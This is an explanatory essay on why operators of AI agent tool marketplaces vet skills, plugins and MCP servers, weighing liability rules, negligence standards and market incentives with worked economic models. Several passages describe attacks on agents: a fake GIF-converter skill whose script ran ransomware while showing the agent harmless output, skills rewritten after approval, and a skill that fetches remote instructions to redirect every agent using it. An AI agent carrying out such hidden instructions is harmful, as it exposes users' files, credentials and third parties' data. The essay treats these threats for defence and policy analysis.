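# Incentives for Marketplace Operators to Vet the Tools and Extensions Offered to AI Agents

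## Agent tool marketplaces and the decision to vet

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, reading and writing files, and calling other services. Much of what an agent can do comes from *agent tools*, which are components written by third parties, most commonly skills, plugins and MCP servers. *Publishers*, the people or firms who write the tools, list them in online marketplaces, and *buyers* install them, usually for free. The *operator* is the company or project that runs a marketplace and decides what goes into it. *Vetting* means checking publishers and tools, either before or after a tool is listed. Some operators do this carefully, while others hardly do it at all.

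### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

The skills that marketplaces offer are folders. The Agent Skills project, which maintains the format, requires only one file in the folder, containing a name, a description and written instructions for a task. The publisher can add scripts, templates and reference documents. The instructions in a skill for PDF files, for example, might be to run a bundled script that extracts the text and then save the result in a certain place. At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills. If a request seems to match a description, the agent reads and follows that skill's full instructions, running scripts as directed. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, found researchers using the word "skill" for at least six different kinds of thing, including sets of model weights.

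An MCP server is a program that offers functions for agents to call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The server lists each function and the inputs it takes. Connecting 10 AI applications to 50 services can take 500 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 60 adapters with one, because each application and each service needs just one. Some servers run on the publisher's computers and others on the buyer's.

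A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a bundle that can contain skills, MCP servers, additional agents and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. The ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024 shared little with these except the name. Each was a description of a remote service that ChatGPT could call.

Anthropic warns users that plugins "can execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges". In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Kapner (2026) explains that these privileges include access to the terminal, local files, and the environment variables where developers often keep passwords for other services.

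The risk is harder to see with skills because part of the "code" is ordinary prose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the actions a skill's description declares from everything the agent is able to do. The buyer reads and approves the description, but installing the skill grants it the agent's full abilities unless the agent's software imposes its own limits. The publisher can then use the undeclared abilities in every later session without another approval prompt. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated this in December 2025 with a skill that posed as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. The model could not catch this because an agent that runs a bundled script sees only the output, not the source. Approval also attaches to the skill's name rather than to a fixed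 version of its contents, so a publisher can rewrite an approved skill and keep the permission. Such a *post-approval change* is a problem for every kind of vetting.

The agent also affects how much a bad tool can reach. Li and colleagues note that a skill runs inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) on Anthropic's cloud service, but in Claude Code the same skill runs with the user's full privileges unless the user turns on the isolation modes. A remote MCP server cannot read the buyer's disk by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends it. A company that makes the agent and runs the marketplace can therefore reduce harm by limiting what tools can reach through the agent, and may find that cheaper than reading submissions.

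### Who runs the marketplaces

Some agent developers run their own stores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has people review every plugin and every update, works with a small group of partners, and accepts only open-source plugins. Cursor's *Marketplace security* still leaves installation "at the discretion and risk of the installing user". Anthropic chooses the contents of its official marketplace at its own discretion and accepts submissions to a separate community marketplace if they pass automated screening. It also awards an "Anthropic Verified" badge after additional review, but tells users that its checks have limits. Kapner describes the Claude Code ecosystem as having no central vetting, which is too strong for Anthropic's own catalogues but fits many hosted by outsiders.

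Open-source projects run marketplaces too. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. It grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of launch, including over a thousand malicious ones that attackers had planted. The official MCP Registry is a *registry* in the narrower sense of a catalogue that records which tools exist and who published them, and its maintainers leave code checking to others.

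Independent directories collect tools for many different agents. One of the largest, skills.sh, lists more than a million skills, according to *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues for the security company Snyk. The smallest can be one person's side project. Anyone can host a plugin marketplace with a code repository or web address and a correctly formatted list, as Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* explains. Unless it made exceptions, a legal duty on "operators" would apply both to companies with security departments and to hobbyists who maintain a list.

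Enterprise catalogues are private. Anthropic lets a company's administrator require a chosen catalogue on every machine, and companies can also restrict which other marketplaces their staff may add. Because the operator and the buyer belong to the same organisation, much of the damage from a bad tool falls on the organisation that decided how thoroughly to vet it. This gives enterprise operators a built-in incentive to vet carefully that no other kind of operator has.

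### What vetting consists of

The steps differ in what they use up (labour, computing, time, the patience of honest publishers) and in what gets past them.

| Step | What the operator does | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Ties each account to a verified person or firm | Administration; some honest publishers give up | A thief takes over a trusted account |
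| Automated scan | Runs fixed rules and language models over the text and scripts | Computing for each submission; staff time on false positives | The tool fetches harmful content after installation |
| Human review | Has someone read and try out the tool | Skilled labour for each submission; delay before listing | The reviewer cannot foresee every request buyers will make |
| Signing | Attaches a cryptographic seal showing who issued the files and that nobody has altered them | Key management for operators and publishers | The signer is malicious |
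| Re-checks after updates | Repeats the checks on each new version | The same costs again while the tool stays listed; slower bug fixes | The harmful change sits outside the package |
| Removal | Delists the tool and disables installed copies | Monitoring, staff on call, a channel to buyers' machines | Mirror sites keep copies; altered files stay altered |

Human review gets more expensive with every submission, and submissions have grown fast. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted several hundred new skills a day by early February 2026, which they consider too many to review manually. Cursor can review by hand largely because it admits few publishers. A scanner handles volume far better, but people are still needed. If a scanner wrongly flags one harmless skill in fifty, 500 harmless uploads a day will produce ten false positives, and the operator must either have someone check them or turn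 away ten honest publishers. Snyk's researchers recommend that operators scan every submission automatically and manually review anything that triggers a critical warning. They may well be right, though Snyk makes scanners and so has an interest in recommending them.

Automatic updates deliver security fixes and malicious changes equally quickly. Each listing in Anthropic's community marketplace points to a fixed snapshot of the plugin's code, so a publisher cannot quietly swap the contents. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off by default for the community marketplace and third-party marketplaces. However, a fixed snapshot offers little protection when a tool gets its instructions from elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill from Moltbook that has the agent check a remote server every few hours and download any new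 instructions. Whoever controls that server can redirect every agent that uses the skill without changing the listed files.

Buyers may overestimate removal more than any other step. In July 2026 a malicious skill on skills.sh gathered more than 1.7 million installations. Li and colleagues report that the hosting platforms took the listings down within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained on mirror sites and on the machines of people who had already installed the skill. A skill is a set of plain files that the buyer copies, and the format has no mechanism for recalling them. An operator willing to pay for recalls would still need the makers of the agents to build that mechanism.

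Buyers can do some of the work. *SoK*, a survey of research on agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), recommends signing, audits of the other software a skill depends on, and continuous monitoring. It also recommends that buyers stay on a specific version of a skill instead of accepting whatever is newest. This last measure requires almost no work from the operator, but buyers have to keep track of updates and get fixes later.

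### Review across three types of tool

Li and colleagues compare ChatGPT plugins, MCP servers and skills on nine points that bear on security. Four of them matter most for the decision to vet:

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review before listing | Yes, automated and human | None | None at the major community marketplaces |
| Expertise needed to publish | High: a formal interface description and a live service | Medium: a working server | Low: one text file |
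| Where the code runs | Publisher's servers | Publisher's servers or buyer's machine | Buyer's machine or a managed environment |
| What one approval covers | One conversation | Every use after installation, unless the agent asks again | Every later session |

Mandatory review disappeared as publishing became easier and as tools moved closer to the buyer's files. ChatGPT plugins went through the strictest review but could do the least damage to a user's machine, because none of their code ran there. This comparison doesn't show that review kept plugins safe, or that it led OpenAI to close the programme in April 2024 after weak adoption. Li and colleagues attribute the weak adoption to the expertise that plugins demanded and their narrow range of functions, and their evidence on the review process itself is a 2023 write-up by a company called CustomGPT. OpenAI could require review because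 it controlled the only plugin store, whereas nobody controls all the places where people find MCP servers and skills.

"None" in the table means that no check is compulsory across the whole ecosystem. Individual operators such as Cursor and Anthropic do review tools, and NVIDIA scans and signs the skills in its catalogue. But a publisher rejected by one operator can list the same tool elsewhere.

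### Four ideas from economics

Agent tools have much the same problem as used cars, which economists call *hidden quality*. A used-car seller often knows whether the gearbox is about to fail, but the buyer cannot tell. Buyers who fear a bad car offer less, so owners of good cars decline to sell. Most agent tools are free, so the problem reduces trust rather than prices. Few users can judge a script, and careful publishers have trouble proving that they are careful. Download counts are an unreliable guide because attackers have inflated them.

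*Harm to third parties* falls on people who did not choose the tool, just as other road users bear the risk when a haulage firm saves money on brakes. If an employee installs a malicious skill and a thief uses it to reach the employer's customer records, those customers suffer, though they may never have heard of the skill. Buyers who shop around for safe tools will not fully protect them, because buyers are trying to avoid their own losses.

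Courts can order a wrongdoer to pay for harm, but the order is little use if the wrongdoer has no savings or insurance, or if no court can reach them. Lawyers call such a person *judgment-proof*, and many publishers of harmful tools are. Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity, so their threat model assumes that an attacker can publish under any identity. The harm that the publisher does not pay for is the *residual harm*, which someone else has to bear.

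An agent tool marketplace, like a street market, needs both sellers and buyers, and each group comes because the other does. If the organiser of a street market inspects every stall and charges for it, some stallholders leave, including honest ones, and the market attracts fewer shoppers. But a market known for stolen goods also loses shoppers. The operator of an agent tool marketplace faces the same trade-off, and will probably worry more about losing publishers when the marketplace is new and has few tools.

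### The question in three parts

A workable standard for enough vetting is to keep checking tools until a further check would cost more than the harm it prevents, counting harm to everyone and the loss of harmless tools blocked by mistake. Trying to stop every harmful tool would take unlimited money and block a great many useful ones. Suppose a year of scanning costs an operator $100,000 and prevents $400,000 of harm, of which the operator would have borne only $30,000, as lost business. The scanning is worth doing, but an operator that considers only its own profit will not do it.

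The money for vetting could come from the operator's other revenue, from fees on publishers, from buyers, or from outside firms that sell security. The choice of source changes who takes part in the marketplace and whom the operator most wants to please. *Operator liability*, a legal duty on the operator to pay for harm done by listed tools, would make the operator bear the whole $400,000 loss, so the scanning would be worthwhile. It could also lead an operator to refuse harmless tools, because a free listing earns little and might cost a lot.

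Little research addresses these questions directly. Jiang and colleagues describe the economics of governance and liability in skill marketplaces as "largely unexplored", and found that platforms rarely make clear who is responsible when a third party's skill causes harm. They searched mainly technical papers up to February 2025, using terms about agents and skills, so they could have missed work in law or economics. Most evidence comes from older platforms such as app stores and browser-extension stores. These also distribute third-party software, but reviewers can analyse its code, whereas a skill's behaviour depends partly on how a language model interprets its instructions. Findings about what makes these older platforms invest in screening probably apply to skill marketplaces better than findings about how well the screening works.

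There are three competing views on how agent tools should be vetted. The first is that marketplace operators should be liable for harmful tools, because publishers often cannot pay damages and operators can screen the tools. The second is that operators will vet tools voluntarily, because buyers leave marketplaces with unsafe tools and are drawn to those with a reputation for safety. The third is that registries should stay open to everyone, and that agent developers, security firms and the buyers' own organisations should do the checking.

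## The view that operators should be liable for harmful tools

In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) make the fullest economic case for holding operators liable. They argue that American law went wrong by "universally setting damages at zero" for most of the harm that third parties do through online platforms. Their examples are social networks and online shops. Parts of the argument also apply very well to agent tools, but one part hardly applies at all.

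### Why suing the publisher is not enough

Spier and Van Loo accept that, in principle, whoever wrote a malicious tool should pay for the harm it does. Economists call the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the *least-cost avoider*, and that is usually the wrongdoer. Someone who writes a password-stealing skill can refrain from uploading it at no cost, whereas an operator has to pay for scanners and staff to find it. If courts could reliably make wrongdoers pay for all the damage, they would have no reason to publish such tools, and nobody would need to sue the operator.

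Courts can't do this reliably, because many wrongdoers online are anonymous or lack the assets to pay a judgment. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who expect to pay for only part of the damage they do will take too many risks and too few precautions. Even wealthy defendants may not pay in full. American courts awarded more than $1.4 billion to families whom the broadcaster Alex Jones had defamed. He declared bankruptcy and reportedly offered them $5.5 million a year for ten years, about 4% of the award.

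The law firm Buchalter (2026) reports that plaintiffs in online retail increasingly see Amazon as an attractive defendant because it has deeper pockets than foreign or hard-to-find manufacturers. Publishers of agent tools are often even harder to reach, since anyone can upload a skill from a throwaway account. The argument for operator liability is weaker when the publisher of an MCP server is a large software company that can pay for the harm it causes. On Spier and Van Loo's reasoning, there is then little need to make the marketplace pay as well.

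### Why operators might not act unprompted

Spier and Van Loo doubt that operators will do enough to keep bad tools out unless the law requires it, partly because "platforms often enjoy tangible economic benefits from the bad actors". Fraudulent advertisers pay for their advertisements, and sellers of defective goods pay commission. Users who spread lies pay nothing, but they hold other people's attention, which the platform sells.

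This part of the argument fits agent marketplaces worst. Most listings are free, so a malicious skill brings in no commission. At most it adds to the count of tools and installations that an operator can advertise. But an operator may neglect bad tools even without profiting from them, because the harm falls on someone else. Spier and Van Loo write that the case for liability "is strongest when the victims are involuntary bystanders", meaning people who could not have avoided the harm by staying off the platform. Customers are in this position when a thief reaches their records through an employee's agent. Buyers can at least switch to another marketplace, so the view that operators will vet voluntarily is more plausible for harm to buyers.

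The case for liability also depends on operators being able to act against harmful tools. When American lawmakers wrote the main immunity for online services in 1996, checking everything users posted looked impossible. Facebook now disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means. Copyright offers some evidence that liability encourages platforms to build such systems, because it is the one large area where American law kept platforms conditionally liable. YouTube handled more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated.

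Copyright infringement is easier to detect than malicious tools. Software can look for copies of a film once the studio supplies the original, but nobody can supply a malicious skill that an attacker has yet to write. Critics also complain that YouTube's system takes down lawful videos. The copyright record is therefore much stronger evidence that liability makes operators invest in checking than that the checking will be accurate.

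Spier and Van Loo also object to basing an operator's liability on how involved it has been so far. If victims could sue a marketplace that reviews its tools but not one that reviews nothing, the safest legal strategy would be to review nothing. They want courts to consider what the operator was technically and financially able to prevent. Under this test, a registry would not escape liability just because its maintainers had chosen to leave code checking to others, although a registry that never hosts the code could argue that it was able to do less.

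### A model of the operator's choice

Hua and Spier (2024) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Holding Platforms Liable*, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2025. The model concerns platforms in general, but in terms of agent tools it has one operator, many buyers and two types of publisher, harmful and safe. Publishers know their own type, but the operator does not. An *interaction* is one buyer's dealings with one publisher's tool. In the baseline version, buyers do not agree to each interaction separately, so they are in effect bystanders.

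The table lists the quantities in the model, with invented values for an illustrative example. Nobody has measured these for agent tools.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of publishers who are harmful | 0.1 |
| αb, αg | Gain per interaction to a harmful (b) and a safe (g) publisher | 20 and 15 |
| θb, θg | Probability that an interaction with each type causes harm | 0.5 and 0.02 |
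| d | Size of the harm | 100 |
| ws | Damages the publisher pays for each harm | 0 at first |
| wp | Damages the operator pays for each harm | Varies |
| p | Price the operator charges publishers per interaction | The operator chooses |
| e | Audit effort, which is also the probability of catching a harmful publisher | The operator chooses |
| c(e) | Cost of that effort, per publisher | −ln(1−e) − e |

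Harmful publishers gain 20 from each interaction but cause expected harm of 50 (0.5 × 100). Safe publishers gain less, 15, but cause expected harm of only 2. The best outcome for society is therefore to have all the safe publishers and none of the harmful ones.

The operator first sets a price and an audit effort, e, that everyone can observe. Publishers then decide whether to join. The operator audits those that do and blocks the harmful ones it catches, and the remaining publishers interact with buyers. Finally, victims sue and collect ws from the publisher and wp from the operator, which together never exceed the harm. The first few checks cost little, but the cost of auditing rises without limit as e approaches 1, so it is never worthwhile to try to catch every harmful publisher.

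### When a price can keep harmful publishers out

The operator has two ways to reduce harm. It can audit, which is costly, or it can set a price that harmful publishers will not pay, which costs it much less. A publisher joins if its gain covers both the price and the damages it expects to pay:

α − θ × ws − p ≥ 0

If publishers pay no damages, a harmful publisher can afford a price of up to 20 and a safe one only 15. Raising the price drives out the safe publishers first, which is the opposite of what anyone wants. Damages change this because they cost the two types such different amounts. Each extra dollar of ws costs a harmful publisher 50 cents per interaction on average and a safe publisher 2 cents. The harmful publisher's advantage shrinks as ws rises, and it disappears at the threshold

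ŵ = (αb − αg) / (θb − θg) = (20 − 15) / (0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 10.4

Above this threshold, harmful publishers can afford less than safe ones, so a high enough price excludes them and keeps the safe ones. A price can therefore sort publishers only if the law already makes harmful publishers pay for some of the harm. In the example, they need to pay for only about a tenth of it, because they gain just 5 more than safe publishers. If they gained 45 per interaction, as a successful data thief might, the threshold ŵ would be 62.5.

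An operator that can price out harmful publishers may still choose not to. Under Proposition 1 in the paper, an operator that faces no liability excludes them only if ws reaches a second threshold, w̃, which is at or above ŵ. Below w̃, it admits them and does no auditing. In the example, w̃ is about 13.5. Suppose that publishers pay damages of 12. The operator could charge 14.76, which only safe publishers would pay, and earn an average of 13.28 per potential publisher. Or it could charge 14, which every publisher would pay, and earn 14 per potential publisher. It therefore charges 14 and admits the harmful publishers.

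Proposition 2 gives the operator liability that would correct this. If publishers pay at least w̃, no operator liability is necessary. If they pay an amount between ŵ and w̃, the operator needs only enough liability to make the higher price more profitable, which is about 14.3 in the case just described. If they pay ŵ or less, pricing cannot exclude them and the operator has to audit. The best operator liability is then

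wp = d − ws − (1 − θg/θb) × (ŵ − ws)

Whenever ws is below ŵ, the best operator liability is slightly less than the residual harm, d − ws.

### What the operator does when publishers pay nothing

The interesting case for agent tools is ws = 0, where no victim collects from a publisher. The operator charges 15, the most that safe publishers will pay. Harmful publishers also join, and each keeps 5 per interaction.

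Blocking a harmful publisher prevents expected harm of 50 but gives up the publisher's gain of 20, for a net social gain of 30. Since one publisher in ten is harmful, the marginal benefit of audit effort is 0.1 × 30 = 3 per publisher. The marginal cost is e/(1−e), where e is the level of effort, and it equals 3 when e is 0.75. The socially best policy is therefore to catch three quarters of the harmful publishers.

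When the operator blocks a harmful publisher, it loses the price of 15 and saves 0.5 × wp in expected damages. So it makes no effort until wp exceeds 30, and above that it increases its effort until e/(1−e) equals 0.1 × (0.5 × wp − 15). The last column of the table shows the cost of auditing plus the remaining net harm for every 100 publishers who try to join, with one interaction each.

| Operator liability (wp) | Audit effort (e) | Harmful publishers left, out of 10 | Total loss to society |
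|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5 | 169 |
| 70 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 143 |
| 90 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 138.6 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 139.3 |

In this example, if a legislature chose a cautious compromise and made operators liable for a quarter of the harm, operators would pay the damages and still not vet tools.

At full liability, the operator audits slightly too much because it ignores the 5 that each harmful publisher keeps. It treats a harmful publisher as a loss of 35, when the loss to society is 30. Reducing its liability from 100 to 90 corrects the error. But full liability wastes only 0.7 per 100 publishers, while auditing at the best level saves 161, so a court that could not work out the figure of 90 would do very little damage by ordering 100.

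The best level of operator liability also depends on whose gains count. Hua and Spier weigh everyone's gains equally, including those of harmful publishers, which is reasonable if the publisher is a careless developer whose tool does something useful. If the publisher is a thief, its gain is what it stole, and few people would want to protect that. Leaving the thief's 5 out of the sum raises the best operator liability to the full 100. The argument for less than full liability therefore looks weak for malicious tools but stronger for carelessly made ones.

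Spier and Van Loo reach a similar discount by considering the benefit to users. Suppose some content does 40 of harm to outsiders, is worth 15 to users and earns the platform 30. Its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, so it is worth keeping, but a platform that owes 40 in damages will remove it. Spier and Van Loo would subtract the users' benefit and set damages at 25, so that the platform keeps the content. A popular skill with an occasional dangerous bug might fit this example, but ransomware that poses as a GIF converter does not.

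Hua and Spier also consider application fees that the operator keeps even if it rejects the publisher. If the operator in the example replaces its price with an application fee of 15, a harmful publisher who expects to be caught with probability e will apply only if (1−e) × 20 is more than 15. Auditing that catches slightly more than a quarter of harmful publishers is then enough to deter all of them, and it costs about a seventeenth as much as auditing at 0.75. The operator has to keep auditing, or the harmful publishers will come back. It also needs a reason to give up their fees, and liability gives it one. However, many honest publishers of agent tools give their work away and might not pay any fee.

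### Strict liability or negligence

In the model, the operator pays for harm no matter how carefully it vetted the tools, which lawyers call *strict liability*. Under a *negligence* rule, it would pay only if its care fell below a standard the court considers reasonable. Suppose the court set that standard at an audit effort of 0.75 and awarded full damages against any operator that fell short. Meeting the standard would cost the operator about 1.8 per publisher in auditing and lost fees, while doing no auditing would cost it 6.8 in expected damages. The operator would therefore meet the standard and pay no damages for the harmful tools it failed to catch.

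So both rules can produce good vetting, as Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, found in a separate model. The rules differ in how many consumers join the platform, which depends on who suffers the harm and whether consumers pay to join:

| | Consumers suffer the harm | Bystanders suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers pay a price | Same participation under both rules | More participation under negligence |
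| Consumers join free | More participation under strict liability | Same participation under both rules |

Buyers usually pay nothing for agent tools, so the bottom row applies. A platform that already charges nothing cannot easily cut its price further, but the promise of compensation under strict liability makes joining more attractive, as a rebate would. In that model, however, the price is zero because each extra consumer brings in money from advertisers or buyers of data. A company that sells subscriptions to an agent may benefit similarly from extra tool users. A volunteer directory does not, so the result has little bearing on it.

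The practical differences between strict liability and negligence may matter more. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what vetting would have been reasonable, which Spier and Van Loo count as an advantage while safety technology is changing quickly. It also invites more lawsuits, because anyone whose loss exceeds the cost of suing has reason to sue. Negligence brings fewer cases, but they are longer and more complicated. Litigation is expensive under either rule, and victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay.

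The choice between strict liability and negligence matters when a tool changes after approval. A skill that takes its instructions from a remote server, as Moltbook's does, could pass review and turn malicious a month later. Under strict liability the operator would pay for the harm, while under negligence a court would have to decide whether a reasonable operator would have accepted such a skill. There is not yet a settled practice for the court to use as a comparison.

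Spier and Van Loo favor a rule closer to negligence than their rhetoric might suggest. They would keep strict liability for cases such as child pornography, where serious harm persists even when the platform takes reasonable care. For typical cases, they think a fault-based rule could give adequate incentives at lower cost. Even committed advocates of liability, then, do not generally ask operators to pay for every harmful tool that gets through.

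### A duty of care with an early exit from court

*Who Moderates the Moderators?*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, proposes a negligence rule for platforms. Online services would have a *duty of care* to take reasonable steps against foreseeable illegal or harmful conduct by their users. A service that took such steps would not be liable merely because something slipped through, and removing one harmful item would not prove that it knew about every copy. But a service that ignored clear warning signs would lose its protection. For defamation and similar wrongs committed through speech, a service would be liable only if it failed to remove material that it knew or should have known was defamatory.

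ICLE worries that an open-ended duty would generate more lawsuits than most services could survive, so its proposal is largely about procedure. A government agency would convene a body of interested parties to certify standards of good practice. A service that was sued could show that it follows a certified standard. The case would then usually end, unless the plaintiff had specific evidence that the service had departed from the standard, should have known about the danger and had a chance to prevent it. The agency's oversight would eventually expire, leaving the courts to develop the rules.

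For agent tools, a certified standard might require operators to scan every submission, tie each listing to one version of the code and remove malicious tools within a set number of hours. ICLE wants the duty to vary with a service's size and the cost of compliance, so a one-person directory could have a lighter standard than Anthropic. A certified standard would make an operator's legal risk much more predictable than strict liability would. But attackers could read the standard, and an operator that met it would have little legal reason to do more.

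The parts of the duty that depend on warnings would help less with agent tools than with social media posts. A court might well consider the hosting platforms' quick removal of the malicious skills.sh skill in July 2026 reasonable, but the removal didn't affect copies that buyers had already installed, so most of the benefit would have to come from checks before listing. ICLE's separate treatment of speech could also cause problems, since the harmful part of a skill may be a paragraph of ordinary English.

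### How well the assumptions fit agent tools

Hua and Spier's assumption about publishers fits agent tools well, because publishers of harmful tools will rarely pay damages. This means ws is close to zero and pricing cannot separate harmful tools from safe ones, so the case for operator liability depends on how well auditing works. Their model also fits in that one approval commonly covers a tool's use in every later session, which exposes buyers to dealings they did not separately agree to. But buyers choose what to install, and the case for liability is weaker in the version of the model where buyers consent.

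The price is the assumption that fits agent marketplaces worst, because the operator in the example earns 15 from each interaction, while most agent marketplaces charge publishers nothing. If the same operator earned nothing from its listings, it would lose no fees by blocking harmful publishers, so even a small liability would prompt some auditing, and a liability of 60 would be enough to raise its effort to 0.75. But every safe tool would cost it 1.2 in expected damages and bring in nothing. An operator that cared only about money would close the marketplace or list only the few publishers it trusted completely. Companies that sell an agent and run a marketplace to make it more useful fall between the operator that earns fees and the one that earns nothing, because they earn something from a good selection of tools.

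The model's treatment of false positives also doesn't suit free marketplaces. The main version assumes that the operator never blocks a safe publisher by mistake. When Hua and Spier relax this assumption, they find that the operator audits less, because it loses revenue with each mistake, and that its liability should therefore be the same or higher. In a free marketplace, the operator loses almost nothing when it makes a mistake, so it may reject far too many honest publishers. To reduce overblocking in general, Spier and Van Loo suggest a negligence rule, lower damages where access is especially valuable, and a right to notice and appeal for anyone removed from the platform. Small operators don't have the staff time to handle appeals.

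In the baseline model, publishers are also either harmful or safe from the start, and the operator's single check either catches a harmful one or misses it. Real tools can change after review, so the operator would have to keep auditing them, and any given level of protection would cost more than it does in the model.

Finally, the model assumes that the operator can pay. Anthropic can, but a hobbyist who maintains a list of plugins probably can't, and liability deters a judgment-proof operator no more than a judgment-proof publisher. If companies with assets become stricter, some of the tools they reject will move to directories whose operators have none. Spier and Van Loo answer the related worry that liability favours large firms by citing a study of American industry between 1967 and 1980, which found that greater liability risk increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.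 They find this reassuring, but it could also mean that dangerous work moved to firms that were not worth suing. ICLE expects specialised insurance to develop in response to platform liability. Compulsory insurance would give victims of a small marketplace someone to collect from, though many volunteer projects would probably shut down rather than pay for it.

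## The view that operators will vet because it pays them

Cursor reviews every plugin by hand even though it leaves the risk of installing them to its users, so it must see some benefit in vetting other than avoiding liability. The usual explanation is that buyers prefer a store with few thieves. Careful vetting attracts more buyers, makes them willing to pay more, and protects whatever else the operator sells. If this incentive is strong enough, holding operators liable would add lawsuits and overblocking without making agent tools much safer.

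### Vetting as marketing

*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) describes content moderation as a marketing tool. The paper models a social network whose only goal is revenue. Its users range from mild (0) to extreme (1), and more extreme users enjoy posting more. All users enjoy reading, but they enjoy it less when they see posts more extreme than their own. The network can delete all posts beyond a cut-off, which drives away the users who wrote them.

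An example with invented numbers shows how moderation can be profitable. Suppose everyone values reading at 0.32, the most extreme user values posting at 0.2, and other users value posting in proportion to how extreme they are. If the network deletes nothing, the mildest 43% of people find it too unpleasant to join, which leaves an audience of 57%. If it bans the most extreme fifth, everyone else joins and the audience rises to 80%. A network that charges a subscription can also charge more, because its users find it less unpleasant. But if people cared much more about posting than about reading, a ban would shrink the audience, and the network would not moderate.

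Facebook is an example of heavy spending without much legal pressure. In 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would spend 5% of its revenue on moderation. That was $3.7 billion, more than Twitter's annual revenue. Regulators and the public were watching Facebook closely at the time, so the wish to please users may not fully explain the spending.

Even in theory, a profit-seeking network doesn't moderate exactly as a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would. In Liu and colleagues' model, it moderates in more cases, and it can be too strict or too lax depending on how it earns its money. The comparison with agent tools is also loose. Readers recognise hateful posts on sight, so a network that removes them gets credit immediately, but a malicious skill looks like a useful one, and a buyer on a badly vetted marketplace may notice nothing until money disappears.

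Companies that make an agent have another reason to vet, which independent directories lack. Someone whose passwords leak through a skill may well blame the agent and stop using it. OpenClaw acknowledged this when it wrote, "Done wrong, an AI agent is a liability." Anthropic can lose a subscription when a user leaves, whereas a directory loses only a visitor.

A few companies sell vetting itself. On AWS Marketplace, the security firm AIR advertises a catalogue for businesses in which every tool is "continuously vetted". A company like this would lose its main selling point if customers found its catalogue full of malware, so its incentive to vet hardly depends on the law.

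### Buyers who can refuse

Hua and Spier also consider a platform where the people at risk are buyers who agree to each purchase, as in an online shop, rather than bystanders. Buyers who fear harm will pay less for a tool. Publishers then earn less and can afford to pay less for a listing, so the operator loses money even if no one sues it.

The size of this effect depends on δ (delta), the share of the harm, from 0 to 1, that buyers take into account when they decide. Buyers might ignore part of the harm because they underestimate the danger, because they think too little about their own future, or because it falls on somebody else.

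The earlier numerical example applies here with small changes. Every tool is worth 20 to a buyer. A safe publisher spends 5 to produce its tool and a harmful one spends nothing, so the gains are still 15 and 20. One publisher in ten is harmful, and nobody pays damages. Buyers cannot tell which tools are harmful, but they can see how much effort the operator puts into auditing and work out the average risk.

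Without auditing, the average tool causes expected harm of 6.8. Buyers who account for all of this harm will pay only 13.2, and the operator can charge publishers at most 8.2. If the operator catches 78% of the harmful publishers, expected harm falls to about 3.2 per tool. Buyers will then pay 16.8, and the operator can charge 11.8. Even after audit costs and the fees lost from blocked publishers, the operator's profit per potential publisher rises from 8.2 to 10.2.

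To find the operator's best effort for other values of δ, consider what it gains by blocking one harmful publisher. This saves buyers an expected harm of 50, of which they take 50δ into account, and the operator recovers that amount through higher prices. In return it gives up 15 in fees, measured before the discount for risk. Since one publisher in ten is harmful, the marginal benefit of audit effort is 0.1 × (50δ − 15). The marginal cost is still e/(1−e), so the operator chooses e to satisfy

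e/(1−e) = 5 × (δ − 0.3)

when δ is above 0.3, and makes no effort otherwise. The last column of the table shows how much operator liability, out of a harm of 100, would bring auditing to the socially best level of 0.75.

| Share of harm buyers consider (δ) | Audit effort without liability (e) | Harmful publishers left, out of 10 | Operator liability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.2 | None |
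| 0.9 | 0.75 | 2.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

If buyers consider half the harm, an operator with no liability faces exactly as much pressure to audit as it did when buyers ignored the harm and it was liable for half. At δ = 1, when buyers consider all the harm, market pressure leads the operator to audit slightly more than is best for society, as full liability did. Making the operator liable would not correct this.

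But the market pressure disappears well before buyers ignore the harm entirely. The operator does no vetting even when buyers take 30% of the harm into account. When they consider an intermediate share, the liability needed is higher than one might expect. Buyers who know they can claim compensation worry less about the harm, so liability replaces some of the market pressure.

### When buyers cannot see the vetting

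Buyers usually know very little about how carefully an operator vets, so Hua and Spier also work out what happens when buyers have to guess. Buyers then pay a price based on the vetting they expect, and the operator cannot change that price by vetting more. If it blocks one more harmful publisher, it pays for the audit and loses a fee, but buyers notice no difference and pay the same as before. So without liability the operator does not audit, even if δ is 1.

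Buyers can work this out too, so they expect no vetting and pay only what unvetted tools are worth to them. In the example, an operator with fully aware buyers earns a profit of 8.2, but it could earn 10.2 if everyone could see its vetting. It would therefore gain from proving that it vets, perhaps by publishing its scan results or letting outsiders audit it.

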